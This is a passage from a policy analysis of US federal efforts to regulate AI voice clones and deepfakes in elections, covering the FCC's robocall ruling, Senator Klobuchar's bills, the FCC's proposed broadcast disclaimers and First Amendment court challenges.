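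Several parties can enforce the TCPA. The FCC can fine callers and take steps to block calls from phone companies that carry illegal robocalls. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to three times that if the caller broke the law knowingly. State attorneys general can sue too. In its press release, the FCC (2024) emphasised that they could already pursue the fraud behind a call but could now also act against the use of an AI voice to make it.

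### Deceptive calls with consent and honest calls without it

The FCC headed that press release "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal", and Klobuchar's office described the ruling in much the same way. Both left out the main condition, which is consent. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, the ruling is not a total ban, despite some headlines. The consent requirement applies whether or not the message is true.

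Suppose a voter agrees to receive automated calls from a political committee. The committee later calls her and plays a clone of a rival candidate's voice admitting to a plan to close the local hospital, words the rival never said. The call can comply with the TCPA if it opens by naming the committee and displays the committee's real number. The rival might still have a case for defamation or under a state deepfake law.

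A candidate who speaks no Spanish might clone her own voice to tell Spanish-speaking voters, accurately, when the polls open. She would still break the law by having the message sent to a purchased list of cellphone numbers, because the people on the list never agreed to receive it.

This makes the TCPA an imprecise tool against deception, but still a useful one, because people who want to trick strangers rarely get their permission first. In 2020 two conservative hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, targeted majority-Black areas with robocalls falsely warning that people who voted by mail could face arrest and debt collection. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that they were fined about $5.1 million. The FCC imposed the fine under the TCPA for calling without consent, not for lying, and neither the calls nor the fine required AI.

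### Klobuchar's part in the ruling

In November 2023, Klobuchar and Collins wrote to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer fraud, about voice-cloning scams. In these scams, a caller might pretend to be a relative in trouble. Klobuchar's office says the letter asked the agencies to "continue efforts" against them. Klobuchar also questioned witnesses about robocall fraud at a Commerce subcommittee hearing that month.

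The FCC opened a formal inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023 and said then that cloned voices appeared to fall under the TCPA. In January, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this, as did a telecoms trade group. The ruling cites their comments but not the senators' letter. Geoffrey Starks, one of the Democratic commissioners, wrote that the FCC was responding to the attorneys general. He did mention a bipartisan Senate bill against deepfakes of federal candidates, plainly Klobuchar's, as an example of what Congress was considering.

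The FCC would therefore probably have issued the ruling without Klobuchar. The Biden call may have sped it up, although the ruling mentions the call only in a footnote. Her letter was at most one more sign that both parties would welcome a decision the FCC was already leaning towards.

The wording of the TCPA mattered more than any of this, and the FEC had no comparable statute. In her statement on the ruling, Klobuchar stressed elections more than she had in her letter. She began with fraudsters using cloned voices "to deceive voters" and then promoted her bill.

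### Whether the ruling will last

Courts now have more freedom to disagree with the FCC. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a TCPA case about unwanted faxes, that district courts hearing private lawsuits must interpret the TCPA themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect but not treating it as binding. A company sued over AI calls could therefore argue that the FCC got the 2024 ruling wrong. It would probably lose, because "artificial" naturally describes a cloned voice. The argument might be a little stronger for recordings that AI only edited, but most such calls would count as prerecorded anyway.

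The FCC itself is a bigger threat to the consent requirement. In August 2024 it proposed further rules, including one that would require callers to tell people when a call uses AI. It was still working on them when Trump won the election, and it has since shown signs of wanting looser regulation.

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on calls to cellphones without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request includes AI-generated voices. The FCC invited comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

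The group's main argument is about free speech. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that the FCC already lets companies call cellphones about parcels, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, and argued that calls to voters deserve at least as much constitutional protection. This has some force, since courts protect political speech more strongly than commercial messages. But political consultants made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in 2020, in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, when the TCPA had an exception for calls collecting government debts. The Court agreed that the unequal treatment was unconstitutional and fixed it by striking down the exception, which left the ban on political robocalls to cellphones in place.

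Club for Growth proposed limiting callers to three calls in 30 days and giving them ten days to act on a request to stop. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a National Consumer Law Center appeal, Rouzer (2026) objects that the limit means little when so many campaigns, committees and non-profits could each make calls. Ten groups could call the same voter 30 times in a month. The ten-day delay is also long near the end of a campaign, when a voter who asked for the calls to stop might keep getting them until election day.

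Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, supported the 2024 ruling and opposes the petition. She predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" and warned that groups already using AI to fake candidates could reach nearly every voter's phone. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said approval would weaken a major deterrent. If the petition were granted, AI voices would still count as artificial, callers still could not fake their caller ID to defraud people, and laws against intimidating voters would still apply. Kramer would have owed the same $6 million. But a caller who used a real number and gave a real name would no longer need permission to call strangers' cellphones with a deepfake.

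The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), and the FCC does not appear to have decided it since. The request lost its urgency once the midterms passed, but an exemption could still apply to later elections. The two Republicans on the three-member commission could grant it over Gomez's objection. If they did, *McLaughlin* would not obviously help opponents in court, because Congress expressly allowed the FCC to exempt some calls to cellphones. The Dispute Index's summary of the case lists Gomez, Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology as opponents. It does not mention Klobuchar, and no public position of hers on the petition is known.

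## The new powers and duties she sought for the agencies

Klobuchar sponsored four bills on AI and elections and cosponsored a fifth on robocall fines. Two would make the FEC enforce disclaimers on AI-made ads, one would have the EAC advise election officials, and the robocall bill would let the FCC collect its own fines. The remaining bill would ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates and let candidates sue, largely bypassing the agencies. Congress has passed none of them.

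### Two attempts at a disclaimer

Klobuchar's first bill, the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), covered ads that already had to say who paid for them. These ads would also have had to disclose whether they contained any image or video made wholly or partly with generative AI. The FEC would have had 120 days to write a rule on how to identify such material and what the disclaimer should say. The disclaimer requirement would have applied from 1 January 2024 even if the FEC had not finished the rule, for example because of a 3–3 tie.

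The bill had two weaknesses. It set no minimum amount of AI that would trigger a disclaimer, which left it open to Trainor's later question about how much is too much. It also did not cover audio, so a radio ad with a cloned voice would have needed no disclaimer, even though the bill specified how long a spoken disclaimer should last.

In March 2024 Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a bill that fixed both problems. The *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) covers audio as well as images and video, but only if AI created or materially altered them. Cropping, colour editing and similar changes don't count unless they would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression.

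This bill would bind anyone who pays for a covered ad, including an independent group. It covers ads that urge a vote for or against a candidate, ask for political donations, or refer to a candidate between 120 days before a primary and the general election. Its list of media includes phone banks. Using a candidate's voice counts as referring to the candidate, so Kramer's lawyers could not have relied on his message never naming Biden. He would have had to say in the call that he had used AI, which would have exposed the deception, so someone like him would probably have broken this law too.

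The FEC would have 90 days to write a rule. It could fine violators up to $50,000 per ad under a streamlined procedure it already uses for late financial reports. Failing to answer a complaint in time would count as admitting the facts. A person who had complained to the FEC could go to court after 45 days without action, instead of the usual 120.

That shorter wait would be useful while the FEC has no quorum. Under existing law, a court can order the FEC to act on a complaint, and if the FEC does not act within 30 days, the person who complained can sue the advertiser directly. Even with the shorter wait, this process would be far too slow for an ad released in late October.

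### Guidelines from the EAC and fines for the FCC to collect

The EAC bill would impose duties only on the agency. The latest version, the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the EAC 60 days to issue voluntary guidelines on using AI to run elections, on cybersecurity, and on responding to AI-made falsehoods about voting. Klobuchar and Collins had requested much the same guidance by letter, but the bill adds a deadline. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, urged senators to pass the 2024 version. StateScoop's *With AI afoot, state election officials ask federal lawmakers for more funding* quotes her as saying that AI moves too fast for under-resourced state agencies to handle alone.

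The bill would also have required the EAC to report on AI in the 2024 elections by 31 July 2026. The EAC lost its last commissioners three weeks before that date, so it might have missed the deadline even if Congress had passed the bill.

The *FCC Legal Enforcement Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would let the FCC sue for an unpaid fine if the attorney general did not do so within 120 days. The bill covers fines under both the TCPA and the caller ID law that the FCC used against Kramer, though it mentions neither AI nor elections. Luján introduced it, and Klobuchar cosponsored both this version and one from 2023.

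Kramer's $6 million fine might still have had to wait, because the FCC would have to give priority to fines above $25 million.

### A ban that candidates would enforce

The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would bar any person, political committee or other entity from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. To be covered, the media must look or sound authentic. It must also either give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression from the original, or make them believe that someone said or did something they did not. Accurate wording is no defence under the second test, so the deepfake of Talarico reciting comments he had only written could break the law if viewers would think he had spoken them.

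The bill would fill the two main gaps in existing law by binding independent groups and covering audio, including fake robocalls. Besides fakes of candidates, it covers deceptive AI media of other people in ads that promote or attack a federal candidate.

Satire and parody are exempt. News organisations are also exempt when they show a deepfake in their reporting, provided that broadcasters say its authenticity is in question and publications say it is inaccurate. Ads with a disclaimer are not expressly exempt, although a clear disclaimer might prevent a reasonable person from being fooled.

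Candidates would enforce the ban by suing. They could ask a court to stop distribution, and that request would take priority over other cases. They could also claim damages. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and might have to pay the other side's legal fees if they lost. The bill gives the FEC no specific task. But it would place the ban in the main campaign finance statute, which the FEC enforces, so the FEC could probably act on complaints as well.

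Relying on courts looks wiser now than it did in 2023, because courts can act even when the FEC lacks the four commissioners it needs. But a candidate has to know whom to sue, and Kramer did not come forward for a month. The bill also gave deceived voters no right to sue.

### Committee votes and a failed attempt on the Senate floor

On 15 May 2024 the Rules Committee approved the ban and the AI Transparency bill, each by 9–2, according to The Verge Today's *Senate rules committee ai election safeguards bills*. It approved the EAC bill unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*. The committee had amended the ban to remove a clause that would have made any violation automatically count as defamation.

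On 31 July, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the ban and the AI Transparency bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop (Congressional Record, 2024). Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected to both bills. Klobuchar said she hoped to work something out with Fischer in the autumn, at least on disclaimers, but neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

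She reintroduced the ban in March 2025, using the text the committee had approved, and the EAC bill that July. By then she no longer chaired the committee. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* showed no action on the ban after its referral to committee, and the EAC and FCC bills were also still in committee. All three will lapse on 3 January 2027, the day before she becomes governor.

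| Bill | Who must comply | What it requires | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Ads Act | Sponsors of federal political ads | Disclaimer on any AI-made image or video | FEC | Never left committee; lapsed January 2025 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Anyone who pays for a covered ad | Disclaimer on substantial AI content, including audio | FEC | Passed committee 9–2, May 2024; failed on Senate floor, July 2024; lapsed January 2025; no reintroduction known |
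| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | EAC | Voluntary guidelines and a study of the 2024 elections | No enforcement body named | Passed committee unanimously, May 2024; reintroduced July 2025; in committee |
| FCC Legal Enforcement Act | People who owe fines for illegal calls | Payment of those fines | FCC, if the attorney general does not sue | Introduced 2023; reintroduced March 2025; in committee |
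| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Any person or group | No knowing distribution of materially deceptive AI media to influence a federal election or raise money | Candidates, through the courts | Passed committee 9–2, May 2024; failed on Senate floor, July 2024; reintroduced March 2025; in committee |

### The FCC's plan for disclaimers on television and radio

A week after the committee votes, Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's Democratic chair, proposed requiring AI disclaimers on broadcast political ads without waiting for Congress. The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines in July 2024 to seek comment on the proposal, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

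The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required stations to ask buyers of political ads whether the ads contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would have had to disclose this on air, just before or during the ad, and record it in a public file. The station would not have had to investigate the buyer's answer. The rule would have covered ads about issues and about candidates, in both state and federal races, and would have applied to some cable and satellite programming. Federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, so a disclaimer is perhaps the most a station could add to a candidate's deepfake.

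CBS News' *FCC to consider rules for AI-generated political ads on TV, radio* pointed out that the FCC could not have extended the rule to streaming services. The FCC's very loose definition of AI-generated content also included anything made with "computational technology" that depicts a person or event, which could cover ordinary computer graphics.

Klobuchar backed the proposal in a letter of 17 September 2024, which the Office of Senator Luján (2024) published. The signatories were seven Democrats and Angus King. They supported disclaimers on both candidate and issue ads, but asked the FCC to exclude long-standing, basic editing tools, much as Klobuchar had in her second disclaimer bill. They wanted the rules to apply from 90 days before an election. The presidential election was only 49 days away and the FCC was still accepting comments, so a rule was unlikely to be ready in time.

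Cooksey had objected before the FCC published its proposal. In his 3 June letter to Rosenworcel, on FEC letterhead, he argued that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers on political ads. He relied on a 1988 appeals court decision that the Postal Service could not add its own disclaimer requirements to political fundraising mail. He also warned that new rules just before an election would confuse campaigns and make broadcasters reluctant to carry ads.

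The FCC replied that the FEC does not oversee television and radio stations and has no authority over independent issue campaigns or state and local elections, Radio World reported. That is a good answer for an ad in a governor's race, where the FEC has no rules for the FCC to contradict, but Cooksey's precedent is harder to dismiss for an ad by a Senate candidate.

The FCC separately needed a law that allowed the rule. It pointed mainly to its general power to regulate broadcasting in the public interest, and asked commenters whether that was enough. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, thought it was not, and wrote in its comment that the FCC's "reach exceeds its grasp" (FIRE, 2024). The Supreme Court had also just ruled, in June 2024, that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The FCC might well have lost in court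 even if the FEC had not objected.

Republicans in Congress complained more about the proposal's timing and who was behind it. *Barrasso, Lummis Block FCC's Eleventh-Hour Election Meddling Attempt* (2024), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, announced a bill to stop the proposal and quoted John Barrasso of Wyoming accusing "unelected, Democrat federal officials" of interfering in the presidential election. Mike Lee of Utah introduced another version in July. Law360's *GOP Senate Bill To Bar FCC's AI Disclosure Rule Blocked* reported that the effort stalled in the Senate.

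Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, dissented from the FCC's proposal and linked it to a Democratic National Committee effort to change the rules before the election (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). He became chair in January 2025, and the FCC does not appear to have acted on the proposal since. In December 2025, Carr said the FCC would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). The FCC closed more than 2,000 dormant proceedings in January 2026. Even if the proposal was not among them, the current Republican majority is unlikely to revive it.

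### Free speech and the courts

Fischer told the Senate that the ban was too broad and that its vague terms would discourage lawful speech. She thought it could catch political ads made with common image and video editing programs. That concern seems overstated, since the bill covers only realistic media that would mislead a reasonable person. Her objection to the vague terms is harder to answer, because a campaign would have to guess what a court would consider "fundamentally different" or accept as parody.

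Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill to survive in court, and that a conservative like Hawley would not have backed a radical one. Trevor Potter, a former Republican FEC chairman who founded the Campaign Legal Center (2024), argued that the government has a compelling interest in honest elections and that nobody has a right to defraud voters. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects many deliberate lies, so the ban's supporters need to show that a deepfake is closer to fraud or impersonation than to an ordinary political lie. Even Protect Democracy (2024), a non-profit that supported all three committee bills, urged senators to narrow the ban to target the most harmful fraud.

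Disclaimers are easier to defend. Klobuchar pointed out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws, and that Republican-led Florida required AI disclaimers on political ads. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate's Republican leader, objected that political disclaimers had only ever told voters who was paying for or endorsing an ad. According to IssueVoter's *Should Congress Ban AI-Generated Misinformation in Federal Campaigns?*, he argued that using them to regulate an ad's content would be new. He had a point, because the cases Klobuchar relied on mostly concern who is speaking. They make an AI disclaimer more likely to survive a court challenge but do not guarantee that it would.

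In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. Klobuchar used the ad on the Senate floor to explain how her bills fit together. She said her proposed ban would exempt it as parody, but voters should still see a disclaimer. California then passed a law against deceptive election content that allowed parody only with a prominent label. The video's creator, Christopher Kohls, sued, and his case tested both bans and disclaimer requirements.

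In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He found that it restricted too much protected speech, and that the label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. He left in place a requirement that audio-only content include a spoken disclosure. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

Klobuchar's ban is narrower than California's law. It exempts parody without requiring a label, and only candidates can sue, whereas California also let people who had received the content sue. Her disclaimer bill is more vulnerable to the judge's reasoning because it has no exception for parody, and the video format it guarantees as acceptable includes on-screen text throughout. However, it allows smaller lettering than California did and applies only to paid ads.

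Kohls also challenged a law in Klobuchar's state, Minnesota, that bans deepfakes of candidates shortly before elections. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case went on. She found that Kohls could not challenge it because it did not cover his parodies, and that his fellow plaintiff, a Republican state legislator, had waited too long to ask her to block it. She did not decide whether a state can ban deepfakes that are meant to be believed.
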